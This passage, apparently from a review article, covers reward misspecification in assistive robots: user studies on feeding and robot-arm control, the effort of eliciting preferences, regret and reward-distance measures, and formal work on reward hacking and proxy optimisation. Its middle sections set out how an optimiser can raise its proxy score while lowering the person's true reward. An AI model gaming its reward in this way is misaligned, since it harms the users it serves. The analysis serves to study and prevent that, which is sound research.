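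That is evidence that a feeding reward leaves out things people care about. But none of the participants used a working robot, so the study couldn't measure how much they would give up for an unobtrusive one. Kashyap and colleagues aimed for detailed accounts from a few people, and six participants are too few to establish how common any of these wishes are.

### Keeping control

A reward for efficiency penalises the person's effort, but some people value making it. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, asked ten power wheelchair users to make popcorn with a robot arm. In one round, participants steered the arm roughly into place with a joystick, then touched a screen to let the software do the fine work. In the next, they did everything with the joystick, which moves the arm in only a few ways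 at a time, so they often had to switch modes. In a third, they could ask for help at any point from a researcher playing the part of the software.

The fully manual round took 940 seconds on average, compared with 328 for the partly automated one, and needed 165 mode switches instead of 17. Even so, seven participants preferred manual control with the joystick, three preferred help on request, and none preferred the partly automated version. They said that doing the task themselves gave them a sense of independence and accomplishment.

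A simple human reward for this task would be

r_H = −c × time + a × control

where control is 1 if the person does the whole task and 0 if the software does the fine work. With the average times, someone prefers the manual round if a is greater than 612c, that is, if control is worth more to them than 612 seconds. A robot reward with only the time term would always favour automation. For those seven people the study therefore suggests a gap in rewards, although the circumstances probably inflated their number. Styler and colleagues recruited them at a sports event for veterans, which attracts competitive people, and most had better use of their arms than typical owners of robot arms. The automated round also came first, so participants had already practised the task when they tried it by hand.

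Preferences were more evenly split in a later experiment. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, had 12 people complete a drinking task and a longer popcorn task. Shared control reduced the median workload, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 40 to 23 for the drinking task and from 50 to 25 for the popcorn task. Participants opened a cabinet door in 39 per cent of attempts with the joystick alone and in over 90 per cent with the software's help. Six people preferred shared control, five preferred the joystick and one liked both. Some of those who preferred the joystick had tried to beat the software's time. A reward for speed and low effort omits something that the five who preferred the joystick cared about, but a reward with a large fixed bonus for user control would be wrong for the six who preferred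 shared control.

In a study by Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm in either a manual or an autonomous mode. According to *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), the autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but after three weeks the manual users were more satisfied on average. The two groups were small, so the difference in satisfaction could be due to who happened to be in each group.

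People may also want control for reasons other than enjoying it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared a feeding robot that asked the user how to pick up the food, when to approach and how to offer the bite with versions that automated one of these decisions. Their ten participants had no clear preference for more automation. However, the researchers had also demonstrated the errors that automation can cause, and a person who expects errors has a good reason to keep control even if they don't value control in itself. The person and the robot may agree about what a good meal is and disagree only about how likely the robot is to deliver one, and the person may be wrong about that. The result is therefore not evidence that their rewards differ, although they may.

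Some people care about who feeds them. The community researcher who helped Nanavati and colleagues with their list had for a long time let only his mother feed him, and sometimes went without food rather than let someone else do it. He expected a robot to be different because it would be "me feeding me". A survey of people with ALS, *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, likewise found that their dominant expectation was to do things themselves, including private tasks such as scratching and wiping away saliva. But some of the wheelchair users in the 2025 study didn't want a robot for personal care. One thought that such care might need a person "for emotional reasons", so dignity can be a reason for or against using a robot.

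*Control Without Control* (2026) proposes that people can feel in control of a robot they never instruct if it responds to their natural signals. The bite-timing study supports this. Participants who ate alone felt about as much in control with the wearable sensors as when they opened their mouth to summon the spoon, and using the sensors took less physical effort. Both people with impairments gave the sensors the highest possible rating for control. The number of commands a person gives would therefore be the wrong feature for a designer to use as a measure of control.

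### The effort of stating a preference

In principle, a robot could ask each person for the missing weights. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested how tiring that is for ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. They watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen and stated their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Each participant used three methods, in varying order.

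One method was a questionnaire, which took an average of 4 minutes and 10 seconds. Another was to comment freely in speech or writing, which averaged 6 minutes and 16 seconds and 73 words. In the third, participants chose between pairs of robot settings. A full set required 153 comparisons, but Shankar and colleagues stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, when participants had completed about 41. At that pace, all 153 would take nearly two hours, and the 50,000 comparisons that Liu and Chen's simulated teacher answered would take about 600 hours.

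Comparing every possible pair is unusually demanding, and an algorithm that picks informative pairs would need fewer questions. But that doesn't always make the process more pleasant. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a problem with choosing questions purely for their information. As the robot's estimate improves, the most informative question compares motions that the estimate rates equally, and these can all be far from what the person wants. The person then sees a series of poor motions and no progress, even though the robot is learning. Dennler and colleagues designed an algorithm that offers better motions over time while keeping them different enough to compare.

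A language model converted each participant's free comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when the robot approaches from the side. Participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the participants had said. Setting up a robot by questionnaire was quicker, and Shankar and colleagues did not test whether robots with these rules behaved better than robots set up that way. They also excluded feeding. Everyone in the study could speak or type, but people with more severe paralysis may find even a short comment difficult.

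This study helps explain why a gap between the two rewards persists once it exists, though it doesn't show that any robot had the wrong reward and is only indirectly about variety. If stating a preference is exhausting, a robot is likely to keep its default weights, and the people who find it most exhausting are often those who depend on the robot most. Showing the robot what to do is no easier for them. As Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) note in *PARAssist*, a demonstration may require people to perform the task they need help with.

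Aliasghari and Nejat try to avoid asking the person any questions. Their system observes which tasks a person does alone and which ones they ask a robot to do, estimates how physically and mentally demanding each task is, and learns which kinds of demand lead to a request. This takes no extra effort from the person, but the system learns only which tasks they want help with, not how they want the robot to do them. It may also infer a preference when the person has no alternative, since someone who can't reach a shelf will ask for help even if they would rather do the task themselves.

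In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), people adjusted the amount of assistance while they used a robot arm. Nobody had to write down a cost function, because each person stopped adjusting when the assistance felt right. All 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, settled on a level. This method is practical for one or two adjustments, but people would struggle to tune a dozen weights this way.

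### Better sensors and longer lists of features

On an optimistic view, the gap between the two rewards is mostly an engineering problem. Little of the gap would remain if the robot could sense chewing, conversation and discomfort, and its reward had a feature for each. The reward's linear form is no obstacle, since Dennler and colleagues, like Shi and Knox, point out that the features can be as complex as necessary.

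The bite-timing study is the best evidence in favour. Padmanabha and colleagues measured how well the robot's starts and stops would have matched those of people who had controlled it with a button. On their scale, 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The sensors scored 0.650 with one threshold for everyone and only 0.674 with the best threshold for each person, so on this measure sensing mattered much more than individual differences.

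Both scores are still far from 1, though. The network's predictions were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average waiting time, so the sensors removed only about an eighth of the error. Participants liked the result anyway, probably because many moments are acceptable for a bite and the robot could stop whenever they began to chew or talk.

It is harder to see how they would help with control. A robot can easily record who is moving the joystick, so control can be a feature. But the 2025 wheelchair study suggests that some people would give this feature a large positive weight, while others would willingly give up control for less work. Sensors that watch the task can't measure that weight, so it has to come from the person, by some method that doesn't exhaust them. A longer list of features can make this harder, because each new feature adds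 a weight to learn.

A list also cannot include constraints that nobody has thought of. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to list every common-sense constraint on a household robot, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They hope that robots can learn such constraints from data. Large models trained on text and images already contain much of this knowledge, which might supply some of the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found missing from rewards. But this knowledge is about what people generally mind, which may differ from what a particular user minds. Sinha and colleagues add that developers train most of today's large robot models to perform tasks well, not to make their behaviour feel safe to the people around them.

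Nanavati and colleagues instead left many of these decisions to the user. Their feeding robot lets the person pause, go back or redirect it at any time from a web page. Five people with motor impairments and a second community researcher used it to eat meals of their choice outside the laboratory, and the community researcher later ate ten meals with it at home over five days. When he no longer wants a bite, he can stop the robot, even though no reward function has a term for changing his mind. But he has to keep watching and giving instructions, which is some of the work that a robot with a better reward would spare him.

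## When a difference between rewards changes behaviour

The two rewards can differ without leaving the person worse off. They can have the same best policy, as user B's reward and the task reward do. They can also have different best policies that the person values equally.

Regret measures the loss itself:

regret = (highest possible J_H) − J_H(π_R)

Here π_R is a policy that maximises the robot's expected reward, and J_H is the expected human reward. For the task-only robot, which always chooses Fast, regret was 4 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C. For any user with spill weight a and force weight b,

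regret = the largest of 0, 2a + b − 1 and 3a + 2b − 2

The second and third numbers are what the user would gain from Steady and Slow, respectively, instead of Fast. Like B, any user for whom 2a + b is at most 1 loses nothing.

A user with a spill weight of 0.5 and no objection to force is exactly on the boundary. Fast and Steady are both worth 8.5 to them, so their set of best policies differs from the robot's, but they lose no reward when the robot chooses Fast. Ties in the robot's own reward are more dangerous. If the robot's reward depended only on whether the food arrived, and all three motions delivered it, every policy would be optimal for the robot. A's regret could be anything from 0 to 4, depending on which policy the training produced.

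Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward misspecified only if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the best possible policy. By that definition, the task reward is misspecified for A and C but not for B.

The definition of regret also assumes that the robot has found the best policy for its own reward. Training often doesn't find that policy, and it may not have in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

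Expressing regret as a percentage of the best achievable score is sometimes convenient, but the percentage is informative only if a score of zero is meaningful. The percentage is 50 for A and 2.4 for C. If A's scores were all 10 points higher, A's regret would still be 4, but the percentage would fall to 22.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding the same constant to the score of every trajectory. Adding a constant to the reward at every time step also makes no difference if all trials have the same length. But if the robot can end a trial early, a bonus of 0.1 per step rewards it for prolonging the meal.

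A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Designers often add small rewards for progress because a robot that earns nothing until food reaches the mouth may take a very long time to learn. But a robot that earns a point whenever the spoon moves closer, and loses nothing when it moves away, can collect points forever by moving the spoon back and forth.

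Shaping prevents this by charging for the way back. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, such as minus the distance between spoon and mouth. At each step the robot receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trial of T steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the trial, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot can't influence the state it starts in, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Liu and Chen's crude task reward is not potential-based, because it scores the distance at every step rather than the change in distance. It could have distorted the robot's final behaviour if they hadn't faded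 it out.

Adding a preference reward to the task reward is usually not one of these harmless changes. For example, adding A's dislike of spills reverses the order of all three motions.

### Similar weights, different meals

How close a learned reward's weights are to the true ones can be a poor guide to regret, though researchers who simulate users often judge the reward this way. Suppose a robot learns C's force weight correctly but estimates C's spill weight as 0.61 when it is 0.5. The robot chooses Steady, which is C's favourite. If it estimates 0.39, an equally large error in the other direction, it chooses Fast and C loses 0.2 points. For A, whose spill weight is 2, an estimate of 20 does no harm because the robot still chooses Slow. With a much closer estimate of 0.9, the robot chooses Steady and A loses 1 point.

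Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, found the same problem in path planning. Their simulated user gave equal weights of 0.5 to a short path and a smooth one. They compared two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both scored 0.98 out of 1 on the usual measure, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. In one planning problem, the first estimate left the user worse off by 0.08 and the second by 0.52. When the goal was somewhere else, the first left the user worse off by 0.17 and the second did not leave the user worse off at all.

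They then tried random weights on three tasks: navigating near people, driving, and serving drinks with a robot arm. Across 1,000 combinations of user and problem for each task, the average correlation between how close the weights were to the true weights and the reward the user received was between 0.41 and 0.45. Individual correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. Because the weights were random rather than learned, many were far from the true ones, and the correlation might be different among good estimates.

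Measuring the user's reward directly avoids this problem, but a result from one situation may not carry over to another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that the reward from a set of weights in one problem had an average correlation with its reward in other problems of 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. So a feeding robot whose weights work well for yoghurt would still need to be tested with soup.

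They also prove that, however close the cosine is to 1, the user's loss has no upper limit unless the weights match exactly. This sounds worse than it is for a feeding robot. If w* is the person's true weight vector and ŵ the robot's estimate, then

regret ≤ ‖w* − ŵ‖ × ‖φ(best motion) − φ(chosen motion)‖

The inequality holds because the robot chooses a motion that scores at least as highly under ŵ as the person's favourite. The loss can therefore grow without limit only if the features can. The features are limited because a spoon holds a limited amount of food and a motor exerts a limited force, so a sufficiently accurate estimate guarantees a small loss. An estimate with an accurate direction but the wrong length may not.

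### Distances between reward functions

A better measure would ignore changes that don't affect behaviour and register those that do. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), first converts each reward to a standard form in which any potential-based shaping cancels out. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

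EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. Nobody has to train a policy to compute it. In the feeding example there is only one choice to make, so standardising a reward just means subtracting its average. With equal weight on the three motions, the distances from the task reward are:

| User | Regret | Regret as a share of best minus worst | Correlation | EPIC distance |
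|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100% | −0.96 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 0% | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Choosing Fast gives C a regret of 0.2, which is two-thirds of the largest difference between C's scores for the three motions (0.3). EPIC distance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so it can be large even when the regret is small, and it is the same whether a person cares slightly or a great deal.

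The result also depends on which transitions the researcher includes. STARC, a family of measures that Joar Skalse and others proposed in 2023, accounts for the environment's dynamics when standardising the rewards. A small STARC distance guarantees that no policy change that raises one reward can lower the other by much, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies under that other reward. A large distance guarantees that some such change lowers the other reward by a correspondingly large amount. Both EPIC and STARC require the true human reward, so they are useful for testing a learning method on simulated users but not for checking a robot in someone's home.

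A designer can usually measure the error of a learned reward on new data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low error doesn't ensure low regret. Suppose a robot learns A's reward from a set of meals in which only one motion in a hundred was Fast. It scores Steady and Slow correctly, at 7 and 8, but gives Fast a 10 when A would give it a 4. The average error is only 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, but the robot then chooses Fast every time, and A loses 4 points compared with Slow.

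For a fixed set of data, a low enough error guarantees the right ranking. In this example, a learned reward with an average error below 0.04 could not have ranked Fast above Slow. If only one motion in a thousand had been Fast, the error would have had to be below 0.004. The rarer a bad motion is in the data, the more accurate the learned reward has to be, and a robot optimising that reward may choose exactly those rare motions.

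### Hackable rewards

Regret concerns only the policy that a robot ends up with. During training the robot passes through many others, and an engineer who sees its score rise would like to be sure that the person's isn't falling. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this into a formal condition. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

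J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_H(π′) < J_H(π)

If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. A change of policy can still raise one reward and leave the other the same. Two rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons if they are equivalent, meaning they put all policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable. If it counts only the attic, they are hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the robot's reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the owner's from 2 to 1. A robot reward that ignores small differences in value between rooms can also be either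 unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a robot reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same robot reward is hackable, because it is higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner gets 2.5 from the first option and 3 from the second.

B's reward and the task reward are equivalent over the three feeding motions, since both rank Fast first, Steady second and Slow last. They become hackable if the robot can choose between motions at random. Replacing Steady with a policy that uses Fast 51 per cent of the time and Slow 49 per cent raises the average task score from 9 to 9.02 but lowers B's average reward from 8.8 to 8.765.

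This is an instance of a general theorem. In any environment, if two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies and neither is trivial, they are equivalent. The proof is easiest for policies that can pick one of two plans at random at the start and then stick to it. Skalse and colleagues show that if two non-trivial rewards were unhackable on this set, one policy would be best under both and another worst under both. Under each reward, any other policy is then worth the same as some mixture of those two. Steady is worth as much as a mixture with 50 per cent Fast under the task reward, and 53.3 per cent under B's reward. Any mixture between those figures is better than Steady under the task reward and worse under B's. Such a mixture exists unless the two percentages are equal, and if they are equal for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

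For policies that choose each action based only on the current state, the argument is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with the rewards as weights. A policy and all its slight variations fill a small region in the space of these frequencies. Within that region, the value under each of the two rewards changes linearly, so unless both values increase fastest in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

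The theorem needs only a small region of policies, so it still applies when restricted to policies that are almost optimal for the robot, or almost deterministic. For example, a policy that uses Fast 90 per cent of the time and Steady 10 per cent has a task score of 9.9, and B's reward is 9.43. Switching to 95.1 per cent Fast and 4.9 per cent Slow raises the task score to 9.902 but lowers B's reward to 9.4265.

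B would hardly notice a loss of 0.0035. B can lose at most 0.05 from any change that raises the task score, whereas A loses 4 points when the robot switches from Slow to Fast. The definition treats the two cases alike. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring losses below some threshold. They also point out that hackability doesn't mean hacking will happen. The definition also counts policies that are good for the person but bad for the robot's score, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Their conclusion that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized" therefore goes further than the theorem. B's robot can optimise the task reward safely, and ends up with the motion that B likes best.

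### Finite sets of policies

Non-trivial unhackable rewards are easier to find if the robot can choose from only a finite list of policies, such as the three motions without random mixtures. The original companion theorem stated that, for any reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit frequencies, there is a second reward that is non-trivial and unhackable but not equivalent to the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the visit frequencies not all lie on one line.

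If the robot can only choose between two policies, Fast and Slow, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other. Two such rewards are equivalent if they agree on the ranking and hackable if they disagree. Adding a half-and-half mixture of Fast and Slow doesn't change this, because its value is always midway between theirs. Steady is a separate motion, so its value isn't determined by the values of Fast and Slow. With Steady added, a reward that gives 1 point to Fast and 0 to the other two is unhackable with respect to the task reward, but not equivalent to it, because it treats Steady and Slow as equal.

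The original proof gradually changes one reward into its opposite and stops when two policies first become equal in value. If the reward changes along a straight line, all policies become equal at the same moment, so the reward at that point is trivial. The correction is small and does not affect the theorem about all stochastic policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is mainly about errors in a robot's model of its environment, rather than in its reward. It proves a counterpart of the theorem for two models of the environment, such as a simulator and reality. If both models are non-trivial and they don't rank all policies identically, some stochastic policy is better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. An assistive robot with the right reward can therefore still serve a person badly if it trained with a simulated head that never moves. The paper also gives a condition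 that limits the size of such reversals. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, ruling out every reversal of more than one point requires the simulator's transition probabilities to be within about 1 in 10,000 of the real ones.

### Comparing the robot with an earlier policy

The definition of hackability compares every pair of policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the optimised policy with a single base policy, such as an existing controller or typical human behaviour. They reason that designers choose a proxy because it seems to match the real goal in the situations the designers have in mind. They therefore require the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the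 base policy.

Suppose C's old robot used Steady and Slow equally often and never Fast, giving C an average reward of 8.15. Across those two motions, the task score and C's reward have a correlation of 1, so the task reward looks like a perfect proxy. A new robot that maximises the task score uses Fast, which gives C 8.1. This counts as hacking because C's reward falls. If the old robot had instead used Fast and Slow equally often, C's average would have been 8.05, and the new robot would have been an improvement. C's regret with the new robot is 0.2 in both cases. A robot can therefore avoid hacking by this definition without choosing the motion that gives the person the most reward.

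The task reward ranks the three motions in the opposite order to A's reward, so their correlation is negative for any base policy that uses more than one motion. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the task reward is therefore not a proxy for A's reward and, oddly, the largest loss in the example is not reward hacking. This use of the terms is defensible, but the definition is meant for rewards that look reasonable at first, and the task reward might well look reasonable to an engineer who hadn't met A.

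The main benefit of the definition is a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation, and let σ_H and σ_R be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

(gain in human reward) / σ_H ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in robot reward) / σ_R − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. The formula applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never did. C's old robot never used Fast, so the formula doesn't cover policies that use it. Switching entirely to Steady raises the task score from 8.5 to 9, which is one standard deviation. C's reward must therefore rise by at least one of its own standard deviations, which is 0.15, and it rises by exactly that amount, from 8.15 to 8.3.

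Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy. These are the median true rewards for four simulated tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with the best penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
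| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy in every task, and adding the penalty always made the results better than the base policy's. However, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best form and strength of penalty for each task, and the designer of a feeding robot doesn't have the true reward.

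Insulin dosing is the closest of these tasks to assistive care. The proxy prioritised the cost of the insulin, and a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step eventually let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the states visited improved on the base policy, but penalising differences in individual actions did not. For a feeding robot, this suggests comparing where the spoon goes and how hard it presses, as well as each small movement of the joints, and starting from a controller that users already find acceptable.

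### When the loss has no limit

Unlike these examples, the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how bad the consequences of an omission can become. In the model, scarcity drives omitted attributes to their lower limits. Besides scarcity and an incomplete reward, the model assumes that the person always prefers more of any attribute, that the robot's reward never changes and rises with every attribute it includes, and that the robot keeps optimising until its reward either reaches the highest level the resources allow or grows without limit.

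Suppose a person cares about the speed of a meal, x, and comfort, y, and values the sum x + y. Both start at 0, and comfort can be at most −x², so doubling the speed costs four times as much comfort. A robot that is rewarded only for speed raises x for as long as comfort can fall. The person's utility is x − x². It rises at first, reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a speed of 0.5, and then declines. The final outcome depends on how low comfort can go:

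| Lowest possible comfort | Final speed | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −4 | 2 | −2 |
| −100 | 10 | −90 |

In the first row, comfort is at its minimum, as the paper's first theorem predicts, but the person still gets the best possible result. In the last row, the person is far worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which this kind of decline is unavoidable. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good for the person is compact, meaning roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Then optimising any incomplete reward can push utility below any level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some level, some incomplete reward allows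 a robot to optimise without limit and keep returning to a state that is good enough for the person.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more intuitive condition in terms of sensitivity, which is how much the person gains from an attribute per unit of resources used on it. The set is compact if three things are true: sensitivity never rises as an attribute increases and eventually approaches zero, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and no attribute ever reaches a point where increasing it takes almost no resources. Increasing an attribute therefore eventually stops being worth the resources it takes. This fits feeding quite well, since a person gains little from speeding up a meal that is already fast enough.

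A feeding robot with only a task reward also meets most of the model's other premises, because a gentle approach takes time and the reward omits comfort and stays fixed after training. The premise of unlimited optimisation fits less well, because engineers stop training after a set number of steps and the motors limit what the robot can do however long it trains. In the three-motion example, Fast has the most spill and the most force, as the theory predicts, but A's reward can't fall below 4.

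The lower limits matter most because they determine how much harm the robot can do. A robot that ignores spills can do only limited harm per bite, since a dropped spoonful is a small loss, but a robot arm that ignores force could injure someone. A mechanical cap on force is a sensible precaution because it raises the lower limit without changing the reward, and it works even if the designer doesn't know how much a particular person minds pressure.

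In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a different method to reach a similar conclusion about extremely capable agents. They ask how many bits of information about the person's true preferences a fixed reward must contain before it is safe to optimise. Their lower bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It also grows as even a capable agent becomes less likely to be able to bring about any particular outcome, because the reward then has to identify many safe alternatives. In a complicated world, the number of bits required can be impractically large. The danger in their model comes from the agent's competence, and random or simple behaviour is safe.

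The result depends on an assumption that doesn't suit feeding. In the basic theorem, learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other, and an extension allows generalisation only within groups of similar outcomes. A person who dislikes a little spilled soup almost certainly dislikes a lot of it, so a single weight gives information about a huge number of outcomes. Feeding robots also have far fewer ways to rearrange the world than the agents in this model. But Marklund and colleagues also observe more generally that, under mild conditions, a reward containing only a little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it to a limited degree. This does apply to feeding. In the speed and comfort example, the robot helps until the speed reaches 0.5 and does harm if it goes beyond 1.

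### Changing the reward as the robot acts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the robot's reward is then also a gain for the person. Such a robot is hard to build because it would have to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed for it. The remedy can also prevent useful changes. A robot that starts with Slow and may not add any spill or force cannot switch to Fast, so A is safe but B stays at 8 when 9.5 was possible.

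Their other remedy is to let the person change the reward at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This isn't enough on its own, because if the robot might sacrifice a large amount of comfort for a tiny gain in speed, the person's only safe option is to switch it off immediately. So they assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when that helps an included one. The person should then reward whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity. In the speed and comfort example, the sensitivity of speed is 1/(2x) and that of comfort is 1, so the person should reward speed until x reaches 0.5 and then stop.

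Under these assumptions, each small step is an improvement as long as the robot doesn't change things faster than the person can respond. If the robot also doesn't change the attributes outside its current reward, and the person always includes the most and least sensitive attributes in that reward, the process converges on the best possible state. Meals suit this approach because they consist of many short, similar bites, and the person can judge each one. But people would have to know their own sensitivities and keep updating the reward, and that effort is a burden for many users of assistive robots.

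The repair method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asks for less. It keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction g:

r_R = r_proxy + g

In each round the robot trains on the current reward. Someone then compares the resulting trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be a simple controller, and the method updates the correction g to fit these comparisons. Many corrections would usually fit, so the method discourages any correction to pairs of trajectories that the designer's reward already ranks correctly. For pairs that the designer's reward ranks wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse trajectory's score over raising the better one's, on the view that designers' rewards mostly go wrong by scoring bad behaviour too highly. This preference fades over the rounds in case that view is mistaken.

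In the feeding example, with Slow as the reference policy, this would work roughly as follows. A's robot begins with Fast. A prefers Slow, so the correction lowers the score for Fast, and the robot switches to Steady. A still prefers Slow, so the correction lowers the score for Steady too, and the robot ends up with Slow, A's favourite, after two comparisons. B prefers Fast to Slow, which agrees with the task reward, so no correction is needed or made.

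On the four tasks in the table above, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and generally needed fewer comparisons. In insulin dosing, though, the policy eventually got worse when it was trained on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair. All the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, so the results give little indication of how many comparisons a tired or inconsistent person would need to make. None of the tasks involved physical contact with a person.

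Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, with noiseless preferences and enough comparisons, the robot does at least as well as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, with the reference policy as the base, but not regret. C slightly prefers Fast to Slow, by 8.1 to 8, so the comparison confirms the task reward. The robot therefore keeps using Fast, even though Steady, which C never sees, would have been worth 8.3.

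## Hidden-utility games: a partner with a private reward

Repairing a robot's reward requires feedback from the robot's user. An alternative is to train the robot beforehand with many simulated partners who want different things, in the hope that it will cope with a stranger. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, developed this approach for Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a serving area. Both score points for every soup that either delivers.

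In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, onion soup and tomato soup are worth 20 points each, and a soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that a pair scores more by making only onion soup. Yu and colleagues trained an AI player for this kitchen with fictitious co-play (FCP), a standard method that trains the AI with a pool of partners of varied skill, all trained to maximise the game score. Every partner in the pool made onion soup. When the AI met a cook who preferred tomatoes, it kept adding onions and ruined the soup.

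### Two players with separate rewards

Yu and colleagues describe this situation as a hidden-utility Markov game, ⟨S, A, P, R_w, R_t⟩. S, A and P are the states, actions and transition probabilities. R_t is the task reward, here the game score, and the robot (in Overcooked, the AI player) maximises it. R_w is the partner's private reward, which the robot can't observe. Let J(π_a, π_w | R) be the expected return under reward R when the robot follows π_a and the partner follows π_w. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies π_a* and π_w* that satisfies

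J(π_a*, π_w* | R_t) ≥ J(π_a, π_w* | R_t) for every robot policy π_a

J(π_a*, π_w* | R_w) ≥ J(π_a*, π_w | R_w) for every partner policy π_w

The robot's reward is the same as in Qin and colleagues' two-reward task, but the partner's reward need not include the task. The partner could receive a reward for handling tomatoes and none for soup.

A game like this can have several equilibria. Suppose two cooks make 17 soups if both use onions, 14 if both use tomatoes, and 1 if they use different ingredients. The task reward is the number of soups, and the partner's private reward is that number plus a bonus of 5 if both cooks use tomatoes.

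| | Robot uses onions | Robot uses tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Partner uses onions | task 17, private 17 | task 1, private 1 |
| Partner uses tomatoes | task 1, private 1 | task 14, private 19 |

If both cooks use onions, or both use tomatoes, neither gains by switching alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although the robot does better with onions and the partner with tomatoes.

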